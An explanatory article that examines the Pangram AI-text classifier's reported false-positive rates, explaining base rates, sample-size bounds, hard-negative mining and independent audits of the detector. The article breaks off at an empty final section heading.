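# The Pangram AI-Text Classifier and Its False-Positive Rate

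## What does a detector's false-positive rate tell you?

Pangram is a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a large language model wrote a text, using a neural network trained on examples of both. Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded the company behind it in 2023, according to *Pangram Raises $50 Million From Andreessen Horowitz* (Faisal, 2026). Their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) reports 99% accuracy on their own benchmark. It also reports that hard-negative mining, which adds human texts that a partly trained detector wrongly flags to its training data, cut the false-positive rate (the share of human texts flagged as AI) from 2.29% to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The company claims a rate of 0.0041%, about 1 in 24,000, for the current version, Pangram 4, according to *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*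 (The Decoder, 2026).

Numbers this small are easy to misread, and one common misreading is off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### Two errors and a threshold

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written documents that it labels as AI-written. Its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI-written documents that it fails to label as AI-written. The FPR's denominator includes only human-written documents, so the number of AI-written documents in the sample doesn't affect it.

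A detector usually gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and labels it AI-written if the score is above a threshold. Suppose five essays by people score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and five essays by a language model score 0.40, 0.55, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. With the threshold at 0.2, the detector catches every AI essay but also flags two human ones, so the FPR is 40% and the FNR is 0%. At 0.5, it flags one human essay and misses one AI essay, so both rates are 20%. At 0.7, it flags no human essays but misses two AI ones, so the FPR is 0% and the FNR is 40%. No threshold brings both rates to zero here, because one human essay scores higher than two of the AI ones.

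The usual measure of that overlap is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ten essays make 25 pairs of one AI and one human text, and the AI text scores higher in 23 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. The AUROC summarizes how well a detector ranks texts overall, but it is a poor guide to rare errors. Suppose one human text in a thousand outscores every AI text and the detector ranks all other pairs correctly. The AUROC is still 0.999, but any threshold low enough to catch an AI text will also flag that human text, so the FPR is at least 1 in 1,000.

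Real detectors show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran 1,992 human passages and matching AI passages through several detectors and raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Pangram's FPR fell from 0.10% (two passages) to zero, while its FNR on text from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 0.45% to 1.61%. The FPR of GPTZero, a competitor, stayed at 0.71% throughout, so the same threshold isn't equivalent across products. Jabarian and Imas therefore also compare detectors by setting a maximum FPR, which they call a policy cap, adjusting each detector's threshold to meet it, and measuring how much AI text each one misses. This seems to avoid the differences between vendors that affect comparisons at a shared threshold.

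(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "A comparison at a fixed FPR doesn't depend on each vendor's scoring scale.")

You need both a detector's false-positive rate and its false-negative rate to judge it. A detector that always answers "synthetic" has no false negatives, and one that always answers "authentic" has no false positives, but both are useless (Emily, 2026, *Pangram is not an oracle*). Jabarian and Imas tested an older open-source detector, RoBERTa-base, that behaved much like the first. It missed under 5% of the AI passages at every threshold they tried, but only by flagging at least 90% of the human ones.

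Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, has a different weakness because it depends on the mix of human and AI documents. If 1% of the documents are AI-written, a program that labels every document human is 99% accurate.

### How often a flag is wrong

A teacher or editor looking at a flagged text wants to know how likely it is that a person wrote it. That probability depends on the base rate, which is the share of checked documents that are AI-written, as well as on the FPR.

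Take 10,000 documents, of which 10% are AI-written, and a detector that catches 95% of those. It correctly flags 950 documents. With an FPR of 2%, it also flags 180 of the 9,000 human documents, so 180 flags out of 1,130 are wrong, or 16%. With an FPR of 0.02% it flags about two human documents, and 0.2% of the flags are wrong. Now let only 1% of the documents be AI-written and change nothing about the detector:

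| Share AI-written | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 950 | about 2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 95 | about 2 | 2% |

In general, with base rate b, the share of flags that are wrong is

FPR × (1 − b) / [FPR × (1 − b) + (1 − FNR) × b].

A 2% false-positive rate produces mostly false accusations where AI writing is rare. Cutting the rate a hundredfold greatly reduces the share of flags that are wrong in both settings. But when 1% of the documents are AI-written, about one in 50 of the better detector's flags is still wrong, even though it flags only 1 in 5,000 human-written documents.

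Even people who take detectors seriously confuse these quantities. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026), a blogger's test from July, explains a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 as the chance that a person wrote a text Pangram has flagged. With the 95% catch rate above, that chance would be about 1 in 1,000 if 10% of the documents were AI-written, and about 1 in 100 if 1% were. If none were, every flag would be wrong, whatever the false-positive rate.

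A detector's false-positive rate is close to the share of flagged documents that humans wrote when half of all the documents are AI-written and the detector catches most of those. Benchmarks often have this mix. Pangram's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* describes a test set that is half human and half AI. Someone who applies a result from such a benchmark to a classroom of mostly honest students will overestimate how strongly a flag indicates AI writing.

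The FPR is also a rate per document, while the harm of a false accusation falls on a person. A student who hands in 500 pieces of work over a degree, all of them checked at an FPR of 1 in 10,000, has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. (This assumes that the errors are independent. If a detector has trouble with particular styles, a few students will collect most of the flags and the rest will see none.)

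### How large a test has to be

If a detector makes no errors on n independent human documents, the 95% upper bound on its FPR is about 3/n. A detector with a true FPR of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors. The upper bound is the largest p for which that chance is still at least 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

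Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has yet observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug studies, warns that zero events in a trial don't show that a drug is harmless, and gives 3/n as the upper limit on their rate.

By the rule of three, supporting a claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 human documents with no errors, and a claim of 1 in 24,000 takes about 72,000. If the detector makes a single error, the test needs more than 1.5 times as many documents. Jabarian and Imas found no false positives in 1,992 passages at thresholds of 0.5 and above, which puts the upper bound at about 0.15%, or 1 in 660. This result is compatible with Pangram's claims, but the sample is far too small to confirm them.

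Making sure the test documents are really human-written matters as much as having enough of them. If a language model wrote one in 1,000 of the supposedly human documents, a perfect detector would appear to have an FPR of 0.1%. Testers usually deal with this by using old text. Emi and Spero used human documents from 2021 and earlier, and Jabarian and Imas used ones from before 2020. The documents must also be reasonably independent, since a thousand pages by one novelist are little evidence of how the detector treats other writers. And the bound covers only the kind of writing in the test. Pangram says it measured its 1-in-10,000 rate on tens of millions of documents, which is ample by the 3/n rule, so it is more useful to ask what kind of documents they were.

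### Why people came to distrust detectors

Much of the suspicion of Pangram began in 2023 with other companies' detectors. Some of their methods are still in use.

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (Emi, 2025) gives the example of a person who eats a bowl of soup for lunch (low perplexity) and one who eats a bowl of spiders (high). Burstiness is the variation in perplexity over a document. Language models tend to produce consistently predictable text, while people occasionally write something unexpected, so these detectors treat low perplexity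 and low burstiness as signs of AI.

Training a language model means lowering its perplexity on the training text. The Declaration of Independence appears there many times in identical words, so the model more or less memorizes it. Emi measured the Declaration's perplexity with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found it low across the document and lowest in the much-quoted first sentence. Emi sells a rival method and so has an interest in emphasizing this problem, but such false positives were public well before that. An Ars Technica article of July 2023, reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *The Reason AI Detection Software Thinks US Constitution Was Written By AI* (2023), discusses GPTZero flagging the Constitution and shows another detector, ZeroGPT, rating a passage of Genesis 88.2% AI-generated.

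Text doesn't have to be famous to have low perplexity. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) argues that European patent law pushes human drafters toward the same predictable prose by requiring clear and concise claims. Perplexity-based detection is still in use. In a 2026 comparison, Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, and Pangram as a trained classifier that uses neither.

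The most influential evidence of harm concerned people writing in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false-positive rate was 61.22% on the TOEFL essays and 5.19% on the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had markedly lower perplexity than the rest.

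Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more native. The average rate of flags fell to 11.77%, which reflects badly on the detectors, since the essays now contained AI writing. They also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the rate rose to 56.65%. That result calls for caution as evidence about false positives, because those essays also contained AI writing.

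(Correction: that last sentence should read: "This half of the experiment is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays and a flag was no longer simply a mistake.")

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors used GPT-2. The two groups of essays also differed in more than the writers' first language, including age and task. Still, sampling error on 91 essays is around ten percentage points, much less than the 56-point gap between the groups. A detector with a gap like this could still have a low overall FPR. If it flagged 61% of the essays from a group that wrote 1% of all documents, and 0.4% of everyone else's documents, its overall FPR would be 1%.

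Detectors that don't rely on perplexity have also failed. In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier much closer to Pangram's approach, a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that it caught 26% of the AI text in a "challenge set" and wrongly flagged 9% of the human text. If 10% of 10,000 documents were AI-written, those rates would give 260 correct flags and 810 false ones. OpenAI also warned that such classifiers can be extremely confident and wrong on text unlike their training data. It withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, citing its low accuracy.

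Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. Turnitin, whose software also checks student papers for plagiarism, claimed a false-positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, and its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimates that the tool could have wrongly flagged around 750 of them. This is a sound way to use a false-positive rate, provided that people wrote nearly all of the papers. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, the same calculation gives 15 papers, and at 1 in 24,000 it gives three.

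Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had turned the feature on with less than 24 hours' notice and had not explained in detail how it worked. The university had privacy concerns about giving student writing to outside detection companies, and these applied even to companies with more accurate products.

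## How was Pangram trained, and what error rates does its maker report?

Like the classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, Pangram is a neural network that learns from pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. Emi and Spero made only slight changes to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and credit their results mainly to how they chose the training texts.

### Synthetic mirrors

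Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. Product and business reviews made up 15 million of these, and books another 7 million. Student writing, where a false accusation can be especially harmful, contributed only 23,000. They kept about 4 million documents out of training to use for testing.

The classifier also needs AI texts, and these have to resemble the human ones. If the human half of the training data is restaurant reviews and the AI half is essays on climate change, a network can separate the two by topic and learn nothing about how language models write. Emi and Spero therefore had language models write a synthetic mirror for each human text in the training set, meaning an AI text with the same topic and length. For a review, they put the star rating, the name of the business and the word count of the human review into a template. With an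 invented café, the prompt looks like this:

> Write a 4 star review for Luna Café. Make the review around 120 words long.

For an essay, the language model first generates a title for the human text and then writes a new essay under that title. Some prompts also include the opening of the human text, which makes the AI text closer in style and the pair harder to tell apart. Emi and Spero tuned the prompts by hand for each domain and removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay about" so that the classifier would not learn to rely on them.

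### Hard-negative mining

Emi and Spero first trained classifiers on random samples of increasing size. Performance leveled off at about 40,000 examples per domain, counting human texts and mirrors together. Even with 100,000 per domain, or a million in all, accuracy didn't rise above 98%.

Pangram's developers hypothesize that most texts are too easy for the classifier. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The resulting correction to the network's output score is proportional to 1 − p, so a text that the network gets badly wrong, with p = 0.1, produces a correction 900 times as large as one that it gets right with p = 0.999. Once the network classifies nearly every text correctly, it learns very little from a random batch.

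Random sampling is also an expensive way to find the exceptions. The first model wrongly flagged 2.29% of held-out human texts, so 10,000 random human texts would include only about 230 mistakes, and all 10,000 would need mirrors. Emi and Spero put the cost of mirroring tens of millions of documents out of reach. Instead they used the classifier to pick the documents worth mirroring:

1. Train a first model on 40,000 examples per domain, 360,000 in total.
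2. Run this model over the pool of human documents and collect the ones that it labels AI-written.
3. Choose up to 10,000 of these false positives at random from each domain, and generate a mirror for each.
4. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set, and retrain.
5. Repeat until the new model is no better than the previous one.

The method comes from computer vision, where most patches of an image are background and an object detector learns more from the background patches it mistakes for objects. The new mirrors matter as much as the new human texts because, without them, the network could learn to associate the topics of those texts with human authors, or simply label more texts as human.

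Emi and Spero never trained on the whole pool without mining, so they extrapolated from a million examples when they claimed that training on random data would have stayed at 98%.

### What mining achieved

These are the false-positive rates on the held-out set, with the reduction worked out from the rounded figures:

| Domain | Human texts in pool | FPR before mining | FPR after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
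| Reviews | 15,000,000 | 1.81% | 0.02% | 91× |
| Books | 7,000,000 | 0.85% | 0.01% | 85× |
| Scientific papers | 3,000,000 | 1.54% | 0.04% | 39× |
| Wikipedia | 1,000,000 | 5.34% | 0.05% | 107× |
| Q&A | 1,000,000 | 2.52% | 0.009% | 280× |
| News | 500,000 | 0.55% | 0.001% | 550× |
| Creative writing | 300,000 | 1.51% | 0.02% | 76× |
| Non-native English | 165,000 | 1.44% | 0.01% | 144× |
| Student writing (not mined) | 23,000 | 0.75% | 0.04% | 19× |
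| Email (not mined) | 16,000 | 6.60% | 0.00% | no errors left |
| Overall | about 28,000,000 | 2.29% | 0.02% | 115× |

The overall rate is a plain average of the rates for the ten domains, so 16,000 emails count as much as 15 million reviews. If the domains were weighted by their size in the pool, the drop would be from about 1.7% to 0.02%, so the 1-in-5,000 figure doesn't depend on the weighting.

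The overall average false-positive rate depends on the table's entry for email, which is 0.00%. Emi and Spero kept email out of training to test the model on an unfamiliar kind of writing. Elsewhere in the same report, they give the model's false-positive rate on email after mining as 0.8%, measured on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They then trained on most of those emails and found no errors on 1,000 they had held back. The 0.00% may come from this second model, although the text next to the table describes email as unseen. If the entry were 0.8%, the overall average would be 0.10%, or 1 in 1,000.

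The email test is arguably the most informative result in the report. The other held-out documents come from the same sources as the training documents. A held-out Amazon review can show that the model didn't just memorize individual reviews, but it can't show how the model treats writing from somewhere new. Mining in other domains apparently did help with email, where the rate fell from 6.60% to 0.8%. But that is a factor of eight rather than a hundred, and the remaining rate is 40 times the headline one. (Emi and Spero put competitors' rates on these emails at 2% or more.)

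The paper has two smaller inconsistencies. A caption gives reductions of 100 to 1,000 times, but the table shows that four of the eight mined domains improved by less than 100 times. The text also describes performance on student writing as unchanged and cites this as a sign that the model needs more student essays. The table shows a 19-fold improvement, which would instead suggest that mining in other domains also helped with student writing.

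### Could a higher threshold explain it?

The mining results omit false-negative rates, a serious gap because a higher threshold alone would also have lowered the FPR. Mining might have much the same effect as raising the threshold. It adds human texts that the model scores as AI-like, while their mirrors are probably ordinary AI texts that it already classifies correctly, so retraining could mostly lower scores.

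Emi and Spero report how much AI text the model catches at a threshold that allows a false-positive rate of 1%, fifty times the headline rate of 0.02%. At that threshold, it caught more than 97% of the output of every language model in their benchmark, and at least 99.6% from seven open models it hadn't trained on. These are good results, but they don't show how much AI text the model missed at the threshold that produced the 0.02% rate.

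### The comparison with competitors

Emi and Spero compared Pangram with other companies' detectors on a separate benchmark of 1,976 documents, not on the 4 million held-out documents. The benchmark covers ten domains and eight language models. They chose its size partly so that the tests would fit within a monthly subscription to the competing products.

On this benchmark, Pangram had a false-positive rate of 0.67% and a false-negative rate of 1.4%. GPTZero's rates were about 2% and 10%, and Originality.ai's false-positive rate was 9.24%. Since half of the documents are human-written, the false-positive rates correspond to about 7 errors for Pangram, 20 for GPTZero and 91 for Originality.ai. The gap between Pangram and Originality.ai is far too large to be due to chance, but the estimate of a threefold advantage over GPTZero is much less precise.

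The benchmark also favors Pangram somewhat. Its AI-written half comes from the same kind of prompts as Pangram's training data, including the two-step method of asking for a title and then an essay. Emi and Spero mention calibrating their model on the benchmark. If that means they used it to set the threshold, Pangram had another advantage over the other detectors.

When its makers tested the 2024 Pangram model on the benchmark, it flagged seven of about 988 human documents as AI-written, a false-positive rate more than 30 times the 0.02% they reported on the held-out set. The benchmark texts may have been less familiar to the model, since Emi and Spero copied some of them by hand from individual websites, or the two tests may have used different thresholds.

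The abstract claims "over 38 times lower error rates" than leading commercial tools, while the body of the report gives factors of 3 for false positives and 7 for false negatives. Pangram's blog post about the report may explain the discrepancy. It repeats the rates above, but its summary gives an accuracy of 99.85% and an FPR of 0.19%. That accuracy implies an overall error rate of 0.15%, about 40 times lower than GPTZero's 6%, so the 38 probably comes from a different run or version of the model.

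### Non-native English

Emi and Spero also tested the model on the 91 TOEFL essays from Liang and colleagues' study, and it flagged none of them. GPTZero, after an update meant to fix this bias, still flagged 7.7%. Zero errors in 91 essays is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the larger tests are more informative. The model flagged none of 3,907 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which implies an upper bound of about 0.08%. It flagged 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities, or about five essays.

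Emi and Spero kept the TOEFL essays out of training, but they don't say whether they also excluded the other two collections. The results are still good evidence that the 2024 model's false-positive rate was far below the 61% average that Liang and colleagues found in 2023. They don't rule out a small difference between native and non-native writers.

### From one label to four

The same approach can also reduce the amount of AI text the model misses. For a 2025 competition between detectors, Emi, Spero and Masrour searched the training part of RAID, a public benchmark, for the AI texts their model got most wrong (*Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, 2025). They added these texts and their human counterparts to the training data and retrained the model.

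With Pangram 3, the detector began sorting text into four classes: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and AI-generated. Its training data includes fully human text, fully AI text and human texts that language models have edited. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the model card for the January version, describes a language model with an added classification layer, trained for three days on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

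Pangram's developers report that they weighted the training loss and calibrated the model to make false positives five times less likely than false negatives. A further adjustment after scoring pushes results toward "human". Favoring false negatives over false positives is reasonable for a tool that people use to accuse others, but it means that Pangram's low false-positive rate comes partly from the threshold and only partly from being better at telling AI text from human text.

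*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), a later card, shows what may be the same trade-off. On a sample of 66,855 RAID texts, the false-positive rate fell from 0.05% in version 3.1 to 0.01% in version 3.3, while the false-negative rate rose from 0.69% to 0.93%.

The cards also report the FPR for different kinds of writing. Version 3.1 wrongly flagged 0.03% of 62,971 pieces of academic writing, 0.16% of 166,194 how-to articles and 3.50% of 12,769 poems. By May, version 3.3 had reduced these rates to 0.02%, 0.04% and 0.49%, but it was still about 25 times as likely to flag a human poem as a human academic text.

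Both cards distinguish tests on sources the model trained on from tests on entirely new sources, but their tables don't show which datasets belong to each group. The cards also don't state whether a human-written text labeled "lightly AI-assisted" counts as a false positive. With four labels, this choice could change the false-positive rate considerably.

### Pangram 4

Pangram 4 came out on July 29, 2026, and is six times larger than its predecessor, according to The Decoder. A newer version, Pangram 4.1, appears in a November paper, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). According to the Pangram 4 model card, quoted in *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), the model reads a document in overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). It estimates how much AI was involved in each window, whether the window mixes human and AI writing, and whether each token is human, AI-assisted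 or AI-generated. It also looks for signs of a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. A final step joins the token labels into passages that begin and end at sentence boundaries.

Pangram's training data still comes from mirrors, which a language model produces by reading a human text and writing a new one on the same topic; the model also makes partial edits to the original (Ronacher, 2026, *Interpreting Pangram*). Pangram's page for machine-learning engineers still lists hard-negative mining among the company's methods and describes hard negatives as formal or repetitive human writing.

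Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, report that the detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.3396% of AI texts. The model card, as Kharisma quotes it, bases the false-positive rate on a million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, which means about 41 errors. The statistical uncertainty on that count is about 12 either way, so the rate on text of this kind is probably between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 34,000. The card's own interval is somewhat narrower than 41 errors would justify. The test is much larger than the 3/n rule requires, and its result is compatible with the one outside test of Pangram 4 on old web pages, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which found 2 flags on 20,100 pages.

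Pangram 4 produces 14 times fewer false positives than Pangram 3 on this test, which implies a rate of about 0.057% for Pangram 3, or 1 in 1,700. That is about six times the rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram (2026) still said it was known for in its press release for the launch. The two rates could both be right, since they come from different collections of text. If so, changing the test set can change the rate that much, and the sequence 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 24,000 is not a reliable measure of progress.

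The improvement from Pangram 3 to Pangram 4 appears to be real. In the company's tests on 519,993 texts from 26 language models, the false-negative rate fell from 1.99% to 0.34%. False positives fell too, so a change of threshold can't explain the improvement. But on DetectRL, another public benchmark, Pangram 4 scored lower than Pangram 3 in every category, according to the company's own results.

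Glickenhaus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9916, which doesn't fit the published FNR of 0.34% and FPR of 0.0041%. Suppose that Pangram labels a text as AI when its score is above a threshold. Then 99.66% of AI texts score above the threshold, and nearly all human texts score below it. AUROC measures how often a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so on those texts it must be at least 0.9966 × 0.99996, or about 0.9966. The reported value is lower, so either it describes different texts or Pangram's labels don't follow directly from the score used to calculate it.

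Pangram's headline error rates apply to English. Across 18 languages, the reported false-negative rate is 1.24%, and it reaches 5.3% for Urdu. False positives are also rare in other languages, and the highest rate is 0.036%, for Ukrainian.

Earlier versions of Pangram were weaker at detecting AI text that had been run through a humanizer. *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs* shows that an older model caught 73% of humanized text, which rose to 94% after training on humanizer output, compared with 35% for GPTZero. The company reports a 98.83% detection rate for Pangram 4 across 13 commercial humanizers.

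The company also tested student writing polished with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Google's Gemini. Pangram 4 labeled 0.01% of these texts fully AI-generated, down from 0.18% for Pangram 3. The 0.01% figure excludes texts that the detector labeled AI-assisted. That label would be correct, but a student whose teacher forbids any use of AI could still get into trouble for running a grammar checker.

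## Do independent tests confirm the low false-positive rate?

Outside researchers mostly agree that Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-generated, but most of their tests are too small to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. The most informative test, which used old admissions essays, suggests a rate of about 1 in 1,600 for the early 2026 version.

### Magazine and newspaper articles

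In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) mainly studied how well people recognize AI writing, and ran several detectors for comparison. They collected 150 articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had language models write a counterpart to each, given its title, subtitle and length.

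The articles came in five batches, each with 30 human and 30 AI texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. GPT-4o wrote those in the third and also paraphrased them sentence by sentence. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro wrote those in the last two batches, and for the fifth it had a guide to the signs of AI writing it should avoid.

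The guide came from the study's expert readers, five freelancers who often used language models for writing and editing. They had no training for the task and no feedback, but their majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles. The one error was an o1-pro article that they took for human writing. Four other people, who didn't use language models for writing, did little better than chance and flagged about half of the human articles as AI-generated.

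| | AI articles caught | Humanized o1-pro articles caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 99.3% | 100% | 0 of 150 |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 90.0% | 3 of 150 (2.0%) |
| Pangram, version trained on humanized text | 99.3% | 96.7% | 4 of 150 (2.7%) |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 46.7% | 1 of 150 (0.7%) |

In the study, the human experts' majority vote caught as many AI articles as the better version of Pangram and flagged no human ones. Pangram claims in the title of a blog post about the study that it outperforms human experts. That is defensible for the experts taken individually, since one of them missed every humanized article.

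The last column shows that Pangram wrongly flagged three of the 150 human-written articles and GPTZero flagged one. Pangram's three errors are compatible with a true FPR anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%, and GPTZero's single error with anything up to 3.7%, so the study can't show which of the two makes fewer false accusations. Pangram's result does look much more consistent with the 0.67% that Emi and Spero measured on their own small benchmark than with its headline rate of 1 in 5,000. If the true rate for such articles were 1 in 5,000, the chance of three or more false flags would be about 4 in a million. At 0.67%, it would be about 8%.

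The study may have overcounted false positives. Its human articles date from October 2022 to December 2024, so most appeared after ChatGPT's release, and Russell and colleagues concede that some may contain AI edits. If the three articles Pangram flagged do, they were not false positives.

The other problem is how they turned Pangram's labels into a yes or no. At the time, Pangram could also return "Possibly AI", and they write that they gave no credit for this label. An AI article with this label would therefore count as a miss, but a human article with it could count as a false positive or not. They also say that they ignored the label, which doesn't clarify how they counted those human articles.

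### The Chicago audit

In their audit at the University of Chicago, Jabarian and Imas avoided the problem of AI edits by using 1,992 passages written before 2020. These were 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models wrote a counterpart to each passage, and Jabarian and Imas scored everything with the May 2025 version of Pangram's API.

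At a threshold of 0.5, where Pangram had no false positives and GPTZero had 14, GPTZero missed less AI text for three of the four models. These are the false-negative rates at that threshold, and again when each detector may flag up to 1% of the human passages:

| Model that wrote the text | Pangram at 0.5 | GPTZero at 0.5 | Pangram, FPR up to 1% | GPTZero, FPR up to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.31% | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
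| Claude Opus 4 | 2.16% | 2.91% | 0.15% | 2.91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.51% | 0.85% | 0.05% | 0.85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.72% | 1.46% | 0.30% | 1.46% |

The right half is the fairer comparison, and there Pangram misses less text from every model. With a false-positive limit of 0.5%, GPTZero detects none of the AI text, apparently because its 14 false positives score about as high as its true positives and no threshold can separate them. Jabarian and Imas also report results for a limit of 0.01%, but one error in 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, so their sample is too small to test a rate that low.

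They also calculate an "optimal" threshold for each genre, the one with the largest gap between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages flagged. They chose these thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the error rates, which makes every detector look better than it would on new text. For Pangram, the thresholds run from 0.0021 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A user could not know them in advance, so the results at a fixed threshold are a better guide.

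This also affects the worst figure in the audit, an FPR of 2.5% on restaurant reviews of under 50 words. The short passages are part of the main set, where Pangram flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.5, so the 2.5% must come from a lower threshold. The published fractions are consistent with a sample of only 30 short restaurant reviews, each counted four times, once per generating model. If so, 2.5% means three flags in 120, and more than one may be for the same review. The rate was 1.9% for short Amazon reviews and zero for short blog posts and news items.

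Jabarian and Imas also put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Pangram still caught every novel excerpt and résumé, and it missed at most 5% of any other group. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the genre and the model. (The AI text came from a simple prompt that gives a topic and a word count, much like the prompts behind Pangram's training data, which may help it here.)

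### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses a much larger set of human texts, from a setting where a false accusation could seriously harm the writer. Isley, Gaebler and Goel studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six application years fall before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released one day before the 2022 deadline. They count any flag from those three years as a false positive.

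Their main analysis uses GPTZero, but the appendix gives the same rates for Pangram 3.1. It lists them for essays and for applicants, counting an applicant as flagged if at least one essay was:

| Year | Essays labeled AI | Essays labeled AI or mixed | Applicants with an AI label | Applicants with an AI or mixed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
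| 2022 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 11.9% |

The essay rates in the second column are rounded too coarsely to compare with the company's claims, but the applicant rates allow a rough estimate. Judging by the published standard errors, about 3,900 people applied in these three years. Pangram labeled at least one essay as AI for about 0.3% of them, or 12 people. That makes at least 12 false positives in roughly 19,500 essays, or about 1 in 1,600. At the rate of 1 in 10,000 that the company was advertising, there would have been about two. The company's own launch figures for Pangram 4 imply a similar rate for Pangram 3 on web pages, 1 in 1,700.

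If a "mixed" label also counts as a flag, almost 12% of applicants in 2022 would have had at least one flagged essay. Some of these labels may be correct, because other AI writing tools existed before ChatGPT and Isley and colleagues only assume that few applicants used them. Still, a school that bans all use of AI might well treat a mixed label as evidence of cheating, and for that school the relevant error rate is 1.4% to 2.8% per essay. Isley and colleagues excluded mixed labels from their main analysis because of the false positives.

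GPTZero's strictest setting flagged 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants in the same years, a higher rate than Pangram's. Pangram also labeled fewer applicants as AI users in 2025, 46% compared with GPTZero's 56%. Nobody knows how many applicants used AI, so it is unclear how much of that gap comes from AI essays that Pangram missed.

In a footnote to their GPTZero analysis, Isley and colleagues report no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or among those who took an English test. This is encouraging after Liang and colleagues' 2023 results, but the footnote doesn't mention Pangram.

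They used a small language model to strip leftover formatting, headers and essay questions from the essays, then compared the cleaned essays with the originals and checked about 1,200 doubtful cases by hand. The cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. They don't break these changes down by detector or year, but the results suggest that leftover text from an application form can be enough to get an essay flagged.

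### Smaller checks

Several smaller tests in 2026 found no false positives. Joseph Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, tested 278 reading responses that his students wrote before ChatGPT. Epoch AI tested 495 passages by well-known authors and got no "mixed" labels either. By the 3/n rule, these 773 texts would support a false-positive rate of at most about 1 in 260.

By contrast, Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, reports scanning the whole novel in blocks and having 44% of it classified as AI. This is very hard to reconcile with zero flags on Jabarian and Imas's 1,000 novel excerpts. Perhaps something went wrong in how the blocks were scored or added up. Anyone with a Pangram account can repeat the scan, and the result is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

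### Could Pangram have memorized the test texts?

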